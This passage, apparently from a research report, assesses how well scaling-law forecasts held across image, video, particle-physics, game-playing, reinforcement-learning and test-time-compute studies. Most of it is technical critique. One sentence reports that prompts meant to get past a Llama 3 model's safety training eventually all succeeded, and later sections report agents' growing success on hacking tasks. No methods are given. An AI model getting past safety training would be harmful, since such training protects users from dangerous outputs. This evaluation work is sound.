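| Task | Plain power law | With a floor | With a shift | Their formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 5 models | 17–26% | 1.3–5.6% | 1.6–8.9% | 1.0–3.0% |
| Language modelling, 5 models | 1.5–2.3% | 0.06–0.19% | 0.07–0.52% | 0.03–0.19% |

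The formula's errors on 10-shot ImageNet ranged from 0.9 to 3.1% across two vision transformers, two convolutional networks and two MLP mixers. It gave the best forecast on more than 70% of the 72 image-classification tasks. On language modelling it barely beat the ordinary power law with a floor, probably because those curves lacked the flat start that the formula accounts for.

These comparisons are useful, but they extrapolate only a very short way. The largest test point had only twice the data of the largest fitted point, so a 3% error is not very impressive. The results show that a floor matters even over that range, but they don't show which formula would be best at 100 times the data.

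The study also gives reason to doubt that an exponent found at one model size applies at another. Within each family of image models, the larger model had the steeper curve. In language modelling, the exponent seemed to shrink slightly as models grew.

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), by Caballero and colleagues, used the same image tasks to test a more flexible formula. A broken power law consists of several power laws joined by smooth bends. With one bend, it is

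y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The bend is near x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. If the floor a is zero, the exponent changes from c₀ before the bend to c₀ + c₁ after it. This formula can describe curves that no single power law can, including ones that get worse before they get better. But even with the extra constants, the fit can locate a bend only if the small runs show some sign of it.

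*Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) presents a later law that predicts 10-shot ImageNet error from a vision transformer's width, depth and other dimensions. It tests the law on one design left out of the fit, which is a fair but very small test.

### Forecasting a video generator

Researchers can score image and video generators by a loss, which avoids ImageNet's problem with labels. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* reports accurate extrapolations for both kinds of generator. In *How Far Can 5.500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) made their forecast for a model that generates driving video before training it.

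The model learns to turn random noise into a video clip, and its loss is the squared error in the direction it moves the noisy clip at each step. The team trained more than 200 models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute:

L(C) = 0.0522 + 0.5955·C^(−0.154)

For a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million clips, the compute curve gave a loss of 0.0753, and a separate curve for model size gave 0.0746. The team then trained the model on 12 million clips and measured a loss of 0.0781, which it reports as a 3.6% error relative to the compute curve.

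This comparison slightly favors the forecast, which was for 10 million clips, while the run used 12 million. At 12 million, the compute curve gives a loss of about 0.0747, an error of 4.4% against the actual 0.0781. Assuming that the 9-billion-parameter model would only match the 1.1-billion-parameter model's loss of 0.0828 after 10 million clips would have given an error of 6%. The forecast was only slightly better than that baseline, for a model only eight times larger. By the same curve, the run should have needed only about 40% of the compute it used to reach its actual loss.

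Besnier and colleagues think the training recipe explains the miss. Training the large model became unstable, so they cut its learning rate to a tenth after 3.2 million clips, whereas they had kept the rate constant in the small runs. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a mid-sized model with the same cut. They also note that a curve fitted to the large run levels off at 0.0748, within 1% of the forecast. This doesn't make the forecast accurate, because it was for the loss after 10 million clips, and 0.0748 is the curve's estimate of the loss after unlimited training.

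The team cut the footage for a 135-million-parameter model from 5,500 hours to 55 and kept the length of training fixed. The model trained on each clip about 200 times, but the loss rose only from 0.0939 to 0.0980, so a shortage of video was not the problem. With only 5.5 hours of footage, the loss became much worse. Language models usually benefit much less from repeated text. One possible reason for the difference is that the video model gets different random noise each time it trains on a clip.

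### A cleaner test on particle collisions

The most accurate forecast of this kind uses particle-detector data instead of photographs. *Predict before you train* uses a transformer to classify jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into 210 categories. As described earlier, a curve fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP predicted the losses of five larger models with a mean error of 0.26%.

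| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Measured loss | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 1.4 × 10^19 | 0.7807 | 0.7859 | −0.66% |
| 35 million | 3.0 × 10^19 | 0.7732 | 0.7706 | +0.34% |
| 67 million | 5.7 × 10^19 | 0.7678 | 0.7675 | +0.04% |
| 126 million | 1.1 × 10^20 | 0.7633 | 0.7634 | −0.02% |
| 397 million | 3.4 × 10^20 | 0.7567 | 0.7583 | −0.22% |

The forecast held even though the large runs used batches 32 times as large as those in the small runs and made about 2.8 passes through the data, while the small runs made less than one pass.

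The loss changes very little over this range, which makes small percentage errors easier to achieve. From the smallest of the five models to the largest, it fell by 0.0276. The curve predicted a fall of 0.0240, so it underestimated the fall by 13%. The team also calculated the loss on training data. By the end of the large runs the models had seen those jets before, so their loss on new jets could be slightly higher.

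The loss floor remained unknown because values from 0 to about 0.2 fitted the small runs almost equally well. The forecasts were still accurate because all the measured losses were far above 0.2. Forecasting was harder on ImageNet, where the largest models were already close to the floor.

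## Do forecasts hold for game-playing agents and reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a model called an agent takes actions and adjusts its behavior to earn more reward. Forecasts of agents' performance have held over tenfold and sometimes hundredfold increases in compute, but mostly when researchers predicted how agents rank against each other. Forecasts of ordinary game scores have been less reliable. In two of the four board games that one team studied, the largest agents did worse than smaller ones.

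### Why rewards are harder to forecast than loss

Unlike a language model in pretraining, which learns from a fixed collection of text, a reinforcement-learning agent usually learns from its own attempts, so its training data change as it improves. For example, an agent that never gets past the first level of a game gets no practice at the second. Results also tend to vary more than in pretraining between runs that differ only in their random seed.

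Reinforcement learning often has no smooth loss to extrapolate. Researchers usually measure performance by the return, the total reward an agent collects in one game, which depends on how the designer assigns points. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of StarPilot, a shooting game that awards one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for reaching the end of the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A curve fitted to the weaker agents would miss that quick rise. Returns can also stop rising because the agent is already winning all the available points.

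### From Elo ratings to win rates

Two-player games offer a smoother measure, the Elo rating, which chess players also use. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A win counts as 1 point and a draw as ½. A player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% of the points, and one rated 400 above is expected to score 91%. These expected scores depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding the same number to every rating leaves them unchanged.

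Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds c points. An agent trained with compute C₁ should then score

E = 1 / (1 + (C₂/C₁)^α), where α = c/400

against one trained with C₂. A straight line of Elo against the logarithm of compute is therefore a power law in playing strength. The system assumes that a player who beats a second player, who in turn beats a third, will also beat the third. It fails completely for rock-paper-scissors.

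### Small boards as a guide to larger ones

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) extrapolated to harder problems as well as to more compute. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Board sizes ranged from 3×3 to 9×9. Training used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. Every saved version of a model played 1,024 matches against every other. Jones set the rating of perfect play at zero, using as a reference MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

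On each board, the best rating for a given amount of compute started near random play, climbed along a straight line and levelled off at perfect play. For a board n cells wide, the climbing part was

Elo = 510·log₁₀(C) − 430·n − 4,400

By this formula, perfect play on the 9×9 board takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP, and each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed by seven.

Jones then fitted the curves to only the smaller boards and predicted the larger ones. The predictions were good even when the fit included few boards, and their error fell exponentially as it included more. Some of these extrapolations were long, since perfect play on a 9×9 board takes about 340 times as much compute as on a 6×6 board. But this was a held-out test, and Jones had tried several curve shapes before choosing one. Hex is also a favorable case because its performance ceiling is known, unlike the loss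 floor of a language model.

Jones also measured how training compute trades off against search compute, which improves play much as longer reasoning at answer time later improved language models. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search compute to reach the same rating, for example examining four positions per move instead of 60.

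### AlphaZero agents that got worse with size

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) found similar straight lines in Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to complete a line of tokens. Playing strength scaled as the number of parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, and as compute to the power 0.55 in both. The table converts the slopes for compute into expected scores and includes Oware, an African game of sowing and capturing seeds, which Neumann and Gros also tested.

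| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the compute | Expected score with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | about 150 | 56% | 70% |

Nobody has established why adding compute increased playing strength so much more in Hex. One possible reason is that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width.

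Neumann and Gros mainly predicted how the best network size, N, grows with compute, C. If strength grows as N^0.88 and as C^0.55, the best N should grow as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. The observed sizes followed this slope closely. But they used the same agents to fit both exponents and to check the prediction, so the match shows that the laws are consistent with each other, not that they hold for larger agents. Extending the law much further suggests that the original AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used networks up to 100 times too small for their compute. Neumann and Gros did not test this, and warned that chess, shogi and Go might follow a different law.

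Loss, the usual substitute for playing strength, would not have helped here. Measured against the moves of a perfect Connect Four program, the networks' error in judging who was winning fell and then rose as they grew, even though the agents kept getting stronger.

In Oware, small and medium agents followed a straight line, but the largest fell clearly below it and were weaker than some smaller agents. Neumann and Gros first suspected that the cause was the way the program presented the board to the network. Two years later, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reported the same reversal in Checkers and proposed a different explanation, based on how often each board position comes up.

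In all these games, a few positions are very common and most are rare. A position's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), so the hundredth most common position appears about a hundredth as often as the most common one. The agents learned common positions best. This is useful in Connect Four and Pentago because the common positions are openings, and later positions become rarer as games diverge.

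Oware and Checkers are different because players remove pieces, so games that branch apart later converge on a fairly small set of nearly empty boards. As a result, some endings are among the most common positions. In Oware, larger networks predicted the outcome of these endings better but did worse on openings. Accuracy on openings matters more, because a search can solve a nearly empty board with little help from the network but relies on the network's evaluations in openings.

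The largest Oware network seems to have forgotten what it had learned about early-game positions. Its loss on them fell at first and then rose late in training, while its loss on late-game positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an early-game position keeps changing as the agent improves, which disrupts what the network has learned, whereas the result of a late-game position is already settled.

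This account is plausible, but the team could not confirm it. Removing all the late turns from the training data did not eliminate the reversal, and the frequency pattern was much less distinct in Checkers. Oware agents trained with other settings earned higher ratings, so the agents had not simply reached perfect play.

A forecast from the smaller Oware or Checkers agents would have predicted the wrong direction. Unlike with many of the benchmark reversals described earlier, developers may get some warning of this one by checking, before they train a large agent, whether endings are unusually common.

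### A smooth measure for single-player games

Single-player games have no opponent to rate an agent against, so Hilton and colleagues used a measure they call intrinsic performance, the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach a given return. If an average of 15 points requires at least 10^15 FLOP, every agent that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15, however much compute it actually used. An uneven scoring system no longer matters, because the measure replaces points with the compute needed to earn them.

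Intrinsic performance I then followed a formula much like the ones for language models:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the other symbols are constants. The formula fitted learning curves from a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and three games from a standard benchmark, but only after the team excluded the early part of training from the fit.

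Part of the smoothness comes from the measure itself, which defines the best agents' performance as their compute and so places them on a straight line. The empirical finding is that agents of other sizes, and agents at other stages of training, also follow a regular pattern. This makes the measure useful for choosing a model size, but a developer can't use it to predict the return from ten times the compute. To convert compute into a return, someone must already have trained an agent that reached that return.

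In a few games, the score itself improves smoothly with compute. In CoinRun, where an agent either gets the coin or doesn't, the ratio of failures to successes on the easy setting was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.40. At that rate, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed about 96% of the time with ten times the compute.

Google DeepMind researchers Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) found a more general solution in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They gave each agent the same test levels and treated each level as a match won by the agent with the higher return. They then used the results to calculate the agents' Elo ratings in StarPilot and in Craftax, a harder survival game. These ratings depend on who wins each match, not by how much, so scoring 20 against an opponent's 10 counts the same as scoring 11.

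These Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 241 points per tenfold increase in StarPilot and 224 in Craftax. The team tested its laws at ten times the fitted compute, then used them to set up a run at 100 times that amount. The extrapolations worked well for Elo but not for mean return. The large Craftax run, at 10^19 FLOP, set a record for the game with 54.0% of the maximum score.

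Forecasts of training settings are easier to judge because their results are reported as numbers. Laws for batch size and learning rate, fitted to runs of up to 10^16 FLOP, predicted settings for runs of 10^17 FLOP. In StarPilot, agents trained with the predicted settings reached a return of 32.0, compared with 32.3 for the best combination tried. In Craftax, the returns were 63.5 and 64.8, respectively.

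Zheng and colleagues criticize earlier studies of reinforcement learning for fitting laws without testing their predictions. This is fair to most of those studies but slightly unfair to Jones, who did test predictions on larger boards. Their own rating doesn't predict the margin between two agents in points, so a developer can't use the curve to forecast a particular score. It predicts only how often one agent will outscore another. With the Craftax slope, an agent with 100 times the compute of another should outscore it on about 93% of levels.

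They also found that during one stretch of training in Craftax, the best model size fell as compute rose, so they left the smallest budget out of the fit. They connect this to ray interference, in which the skills an agent already has dominate the experience it collects and hinder it from learning new ones. They conclude that some games may have no scaling law.

### NetHack: training the predicted agent

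*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in NetHack* (Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues, 2023) tried to forecast progress on NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game that was still very hard for AI agents. Most of its agents used imitation learning, which trains a model to predict an expert's recorded moves. The expert here was AutoAscend, a program with hand-written rules. Imitation learning is easier to forecast than reinforcement learning because the data are fixed and there is an ordinary loss.

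The first version of the study fitted curves to runs of up to 10^18 FLOP and used them to estimate what it would take to match AutoAscend's score of about 10,000. Based on an early fit, the team trained a 30-million-parameter model on 115 billion samples, using about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The model scored 5,218 with a fixed starting character and 2,740 with random ones. These scores were at least twice those of earlier neural agents but far below the target.

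The shortfall came partly from the early fit. The team's final published curve predicts a score of 10,000 at nearly twice the compute this agent used. At the agent's actual compute, it predicts about 7,100, which is still 36% higher than the agent scored even with the fixed character.

In a later version, Tuyls and colleagues switched to a different network, gave it information about the player's inventory, and made more modest forecasts. They predicted the loss of an agent trained on 40 billion samples, and the scores of agents trained on 40 and 55 billion. The loss matched the forecast almost perfectly, and the scores were slightly better than predicted. The learning rate gradually decreased in the large runs but stayed constant in the small ones, which may explain the higher scores.

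The best of these agents scored 7,784, while AutoAscend averages 17,274 with the same character. The revised curve levels off well below the expert's score, so if it is right, no amount of compute would close the gap. The team suspects the agent sees too little of the game's history, since AutoAscend keeps track of much earlier events. On Atari games, where a single screen shows nearly everything that matters, the curves levelled off at the expert's score.

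The study also extrapolates much further for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It used two methods to forecast what an agent would need to reach the average human score of 127,000. One gave 4.4 billion parameters and 13.2 trillion interactions, and the other gave 67 billion parameters and 0.93 trillion interactions. Either would take nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about five million times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The team did not attempt such a run, and the two forecasts differ too much to rely on.

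### The S-curve for language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models after pretraining. In the simplest case the model attempts math problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The natural measure is the pass rate. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

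R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before this training, and C is the compute in GPU-hours. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A is the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. This ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, so a different recipe can have a different ceiling.

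The largest test used a model with 8 billion parameters. The team fitted a curve to the model's pass rate between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, then continued the same run to 100,000. They measured the pass rate on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. The later results stayed close to the predicted curve. The original fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. The difference is within the margin of about two points that the team estimated from three repeated runs.

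The forecast was accurate, but it was an easy one to make. Under the published constants, the model had already made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and should have made 98% by 100,000. The pass rate therefore had at most three points left to rise between the two, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly as good. The forecast also used data from half of the run it was predicting. A larger mixture-of-experts model gave a somewhat harder test, because its curve rises by up to six points between 16,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Its results also stayed close to the prediction.

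The choice of formula still mattered a lot. An ordinary power law fitted to the same first half of the 8-billion-parameter run gave a ceiling of 100%. When the team dropped the results before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74%, while the S-curve's stayed at 64.5%.

The curve is probably most useful for comparing recipes, because the recipe that leads early may have the lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with batches of 768 and 2,048 attempts. Their fitted curves put the small-batch run at 79% of its eventual gain by 5,000 GPU-hours, and the large-batch run at 21%. But the large batch had the higher ceiling, 64.5% compared with 61%, so a developer who picked the leader at that point would have chosen the worse recipe for a long run.

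A fitted ceiling is of no use if training breaks down before reaching it. One widely used recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. The team traces many such failures to answers that grew too long and were cut off. At the smaller batch size, training typically broke down once 10 to 15% of answers were cut off, so this share is a useful warning sign. ScaleRL, the recipe that reached 100,000 GPU-hours, mostly kept that share below 5%.

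The pass rate on held-out problems of familiar kinds can also fail to predict performance on other tests. In some small-batch runs, that pass rate was still rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped improving.

### A straight line or an S?

Few developers can afford to train until the curve flattens, and without that part of the curve the ceiling is hard to estimate. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law that several other teams had used:

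R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute and b is the slope. Both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in the early results, on average. They also gave reliable forecasts at up to twice the fitted compute for math problems and for the average over all tasks. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more because training on those tasks was noisier.

Extrapolating to twice the compute barely distinguishes the two laws. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a straight line tangent to the S-curve at its midpoint predicts 79% of the model's eventual gain at twice the midpoint compute, while the S-curve predicts 76%. At ten times the midpoint compute, the line predicts 148%, well above the ceiling, while the S-curve predicts 98%.

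## Where did test-time compute curves flatten?

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question. A model can use it for one longer chain of reasoning, where later steps build on earlier ones, or for many separate attempts, with the final answer chosen from among them. In a 2024 test on math problems where the answer was chosen by majority vote, extra attempts stopped helping after about 100. Longer chains have kept helping in some settings, and in 2026 agents working on long software and hacking tasks were still improving after tens of millions of tokens.

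### The o1 chart

The best-known curve comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. The chart plots o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard math exam for high-school students, against test-time compute on a logarithmic axis, and the points rise in roughly a straight line. It counts only problems that o1 solved in a single attempt, so it measures the benefit of longer reasoning.

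The compute axis has no numbers, as the research organization Forethought points out in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), so outsiders can't calculate the slope or check a prediction against it. Because the axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each further gain of, say, ten points requires multiplying the compute by the same factor.

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the true curve has to bend into an S-shape, like the reinforcement-learning curves in the previous section. Forethought notes that such curves usually look straight between about 20% and 80%, so a straight stretch in that range is little help in predicting where the curve will level off.

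### Why repeated attempts follow a power law

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues used test-time compute to give models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Gemma-2B, a small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250.

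Many of the curves lay close to

−log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast and Apple's direct law have a similar form, with training compute in place of k. But Brown and colleagues fitted this formula to finished curves instead of predicting new ones, and it fitted one set of formal proofs poorly.

The power law is surprising because no single problem follows it. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this on 128 math problems and showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty.

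In this invented benchmark, the model's chance of solving a problem on each attempt is 10% for half of the problems, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. The table gives the share of problems still unsolved.

| Attempts | Problems with a 10% chance | Problems with a 1% chance | Problems with a 0.1% chance | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
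| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.004% | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0.005% | 8% |

Each group of problems goes from mostly unsolved to almost entirely solved within about two rows. The remaining problems are in the harder groups, each half the size of the one before. From ten attempts onward, the unsolved share of the whole benchmark halves with each tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

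Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, in general, if the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero, then −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b) for large k. The reverse also holds under mild conditions, so a lasting power law implies a heavy tail of very hard problems. The theory also explains why one Llama 3 model's curve fell faster than any power law in tests of prompts meant to get past safety training. Every prompt eventually succeeded against that model, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

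This suggests that pass@k can be forecast with less compute by estimating the spread of single-attempt success rates and calculating the curve from that. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the usual fit's. Real benchmarks are harder to forecast because the result depends on problems whose success rates are too low to measure with a small sample. A problem with a 0.01% chance of being solved per attempt goes unsolved in 1,000 attempts about 90% of the time, so it usually can't be distinguished from an impossible one.

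### Choosing among the attempts

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can find the correct attempt. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but most questions have no such tool. Brown and colleagues tested three methods on math problems: majority voting, a reward model (a separate model that scores answers), and a combination of the two. All three levelled off at around 100 attempts.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
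|---|---|---|
| At least one correct attempt | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Correct answer chosen, for the method that improved most | 40.50% | 41.41% |

The accuracy of majority voting levels off because more votes only identify the model's most common answer more reliably. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With ten attempts, the correct answer sometimes gets the most votes by chance, but with 10,000 it almost never does. As attempts increase, accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

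A reward model could in principle pick out a rare correct answer, but the one in this test seldom did. The reasoning behind the answers probably contained enough information to identify the correct ones. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers on easier math problems, and over 90% were sound, even on problems that the model generating the answers rarely solved.

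Better selection among attempts can raise the score at which the curve flattens. On the 2024 AIME, o1 scored 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000. Some of the last ten-point gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the scoring function. OpenAI's test on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics separates the two effects better. With 50 submissions per problem, a version of o1 scored 213 points using OpenAI's selection method and would have averaged 156 with randomly chosen submissions. With 10,000 submissions and no selection method, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, because the contest's grader identified the best submissions.

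Even automatic tests can mislead. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the tests wrongly accept 1% of faulty programs, only about 9% of the accepted programs will be correct, however many attempts the model makes.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked examples. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. This raised its AIME score from 50% to 57%, but the curve flattened after six forced extensions. Too many extensions could send the model into repetitive loops, and the context window also limited how long it could reason.

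The gain is less certain than it looks, because seven points on a 30-problem test is only two more problems solved. On MATH500, where the model already scored 92.6%, the same method added 0.4 points.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents tasks on which overthinking caused models to make mistakes. Other researchers had described overthinking mainly as a waste of compute, with models writing long answers to trivial questions. In one of the paper's tasks, the model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, given irrelevant math puzzles, and asked how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90% as it reasoned for longer.

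"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" tested the effect of longer reasoning in two ways. The controlled setup varied how much reasoning the model was asked to do, while the natural setup ranked five sampled answers to each question by length. With five distracting puzzles, DeepSeek R1's accuracy in the natural setup fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but the controlled setup showed no such fall. The controlled result is better evidence about the effect of a larger reasoning budget, because in the natural setup confusion could have made an answer both long and wrong, and cutting it short might not have helped.

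The reason for the decline differed between tasks. When asked to predict students' grades from their habits, Opus 4 first relied mostly on study hours, the best predictor. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Adding examples with known grades largely fixed this. On logic puzzles, the longest answers often contained needless second-guessing.

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to find failures, so the results show that accuracy can fall with longer reasoning, but not how often it does. Accuracy held up on standard arithmetic benchmarks and declined little even on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse. The kind of task matters in vision too. *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a larger token budget brought no gain or made results worse on a test of everyday images, and often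 did so on a test of visual hallucination.

### What o3's extra points cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 at two levels of compute. The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) are for 100 semi-private tasks:

| Attempts per task | Total tokens | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
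| 6 | 33.5 million | 75.7% | $26 |
| 1,024 | 5.7 billion | 87.5% | $4,560 |

The second setting used about 172 times as much compute and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, reaching 100% would cost about $1 million per task, and probably more, since the curve should flatten near the top. Paying a person to solve a task cost about $5. ARC Prize revised its cost estimates twice in 2025, so the compute ratio is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

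The o3 preview's two scores are too few to show the shape of a curve, and they can't be compared directly with o1's scores on the same puzzles because the two models never ran at the same cost. Forethought points out that some of o3's apparent progress came from spending more, and some from OpenAI training the preview on part of the benchmark's public training set.

OpenAI released a different model in April 2025, so its results don't extend this curve. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. The tasks it didn't answer tended to be harder, so the 82% isn't evidence of a large gain. On tasks that it solved at both medium and high effort, high effort used more tokens to reach the same answers.

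### Did the plateaus move with newer models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested agents on hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported in March 2026 that older models had mostly levelled off early, but models released from November 2025 onward benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens. An average run at the full budget cost around $10.

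McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the comparison to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. They let each model keep working after its first answer and summarized old text when the context filled up. Scores kept rising well past the usual compute budgets on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets.

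AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that every model's performance levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, for example by running code. Something similar may explain why, in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a larger budget raised scores on hacking tasks but did not meaningfully raise them on a test of defensive security work.

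These curves measure something different from OpenAI's o1 chart. In one of the two setups used by McFadyen and colleagues, and in all their hacking tests, the evaluator told the model whether it had succeeded and ended the run at the first success. The score therefore cannot fall as the budget grows, much like pass@k. This scoring is fair for a hacking exercise, where an agent usually knows when it has got in, but too generous for questions whose answers nobody can check.

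Long tasks also need more tokens because there is more to do. AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any agent needed for a task grew roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. No model finished a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens. Scores on a benchmark with tasks of many lengths can therefore rise smoothly as the token budget grows, because each increase brings slightly longer tasks within reach. In *Gym-Anything* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary software, Gemini 3 Flash solved 2.0% of long tasks with about 50 steps, 2.5% with 100 and 11.5% with around 1,300.

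AISI also estimated the length of hacking tasks that the best models complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14. AISI's relationship between tokens and task length implies that the 20-fold larger budget would have increased it at least 20-fold if tokens were the only limit. It rose only about sevenfold, which suggests that many of the longer tasks failed for other reasons.

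The token budget also affects forecasts. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend in task length was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Extending the lower-budget trend would have predicted slower progress, even though both trends cover the same models.

### One long run or several short ones?

A longer run may not be the best use of compute, even if its curve is still rising. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared long agent runs with starting afresh and keeping the best result, using 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where each attempt gets a score.

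Independent attempts give a simple baseline. Suppose one player makes n attempts, another makes m, and each keeps its best. All n + m attempts are equally likely to be the best overall, so the first player wins with probability n/(n + m), which is an Elo lead of 400·log₁₀(n/m). If there are no ties, making ten times as many attempts therefore adds exactly 400 points on any problem.

Four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, ran for up to 100 million tokens. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, because they learned from their earlier attempts. With all the problems combined, every system's gain per tenfold increase had fallen below 400 points by the largest budgets. The agents were still improving, but spending the next tokens on a fresh start would have helped more. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that agents commit to an approach early and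 then have difficulty switching to another.

They used the crossing point, where an agent's gains fall below the baseline, to choose how to divide a token budget into sessions. On one packing problem, that point came at 38 million tokens, and they predicted that three sessions would be the best use of 100 million. Three sessions did beat the other five options tested, scoring 264 points more than one long session and 355 more than ten short ones. But their rule rounds down, so dividing 100 by 38 gives two sessions rather than three, which makes the test a little less clean.

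The best human contestants in similar programming contests showed the opposite pattern, with larger gains from each doubling of time over 10 to 14 days. But Liu and colleagues studied only the top 50 finishers in each contest, which favors people who kept improving until the end.

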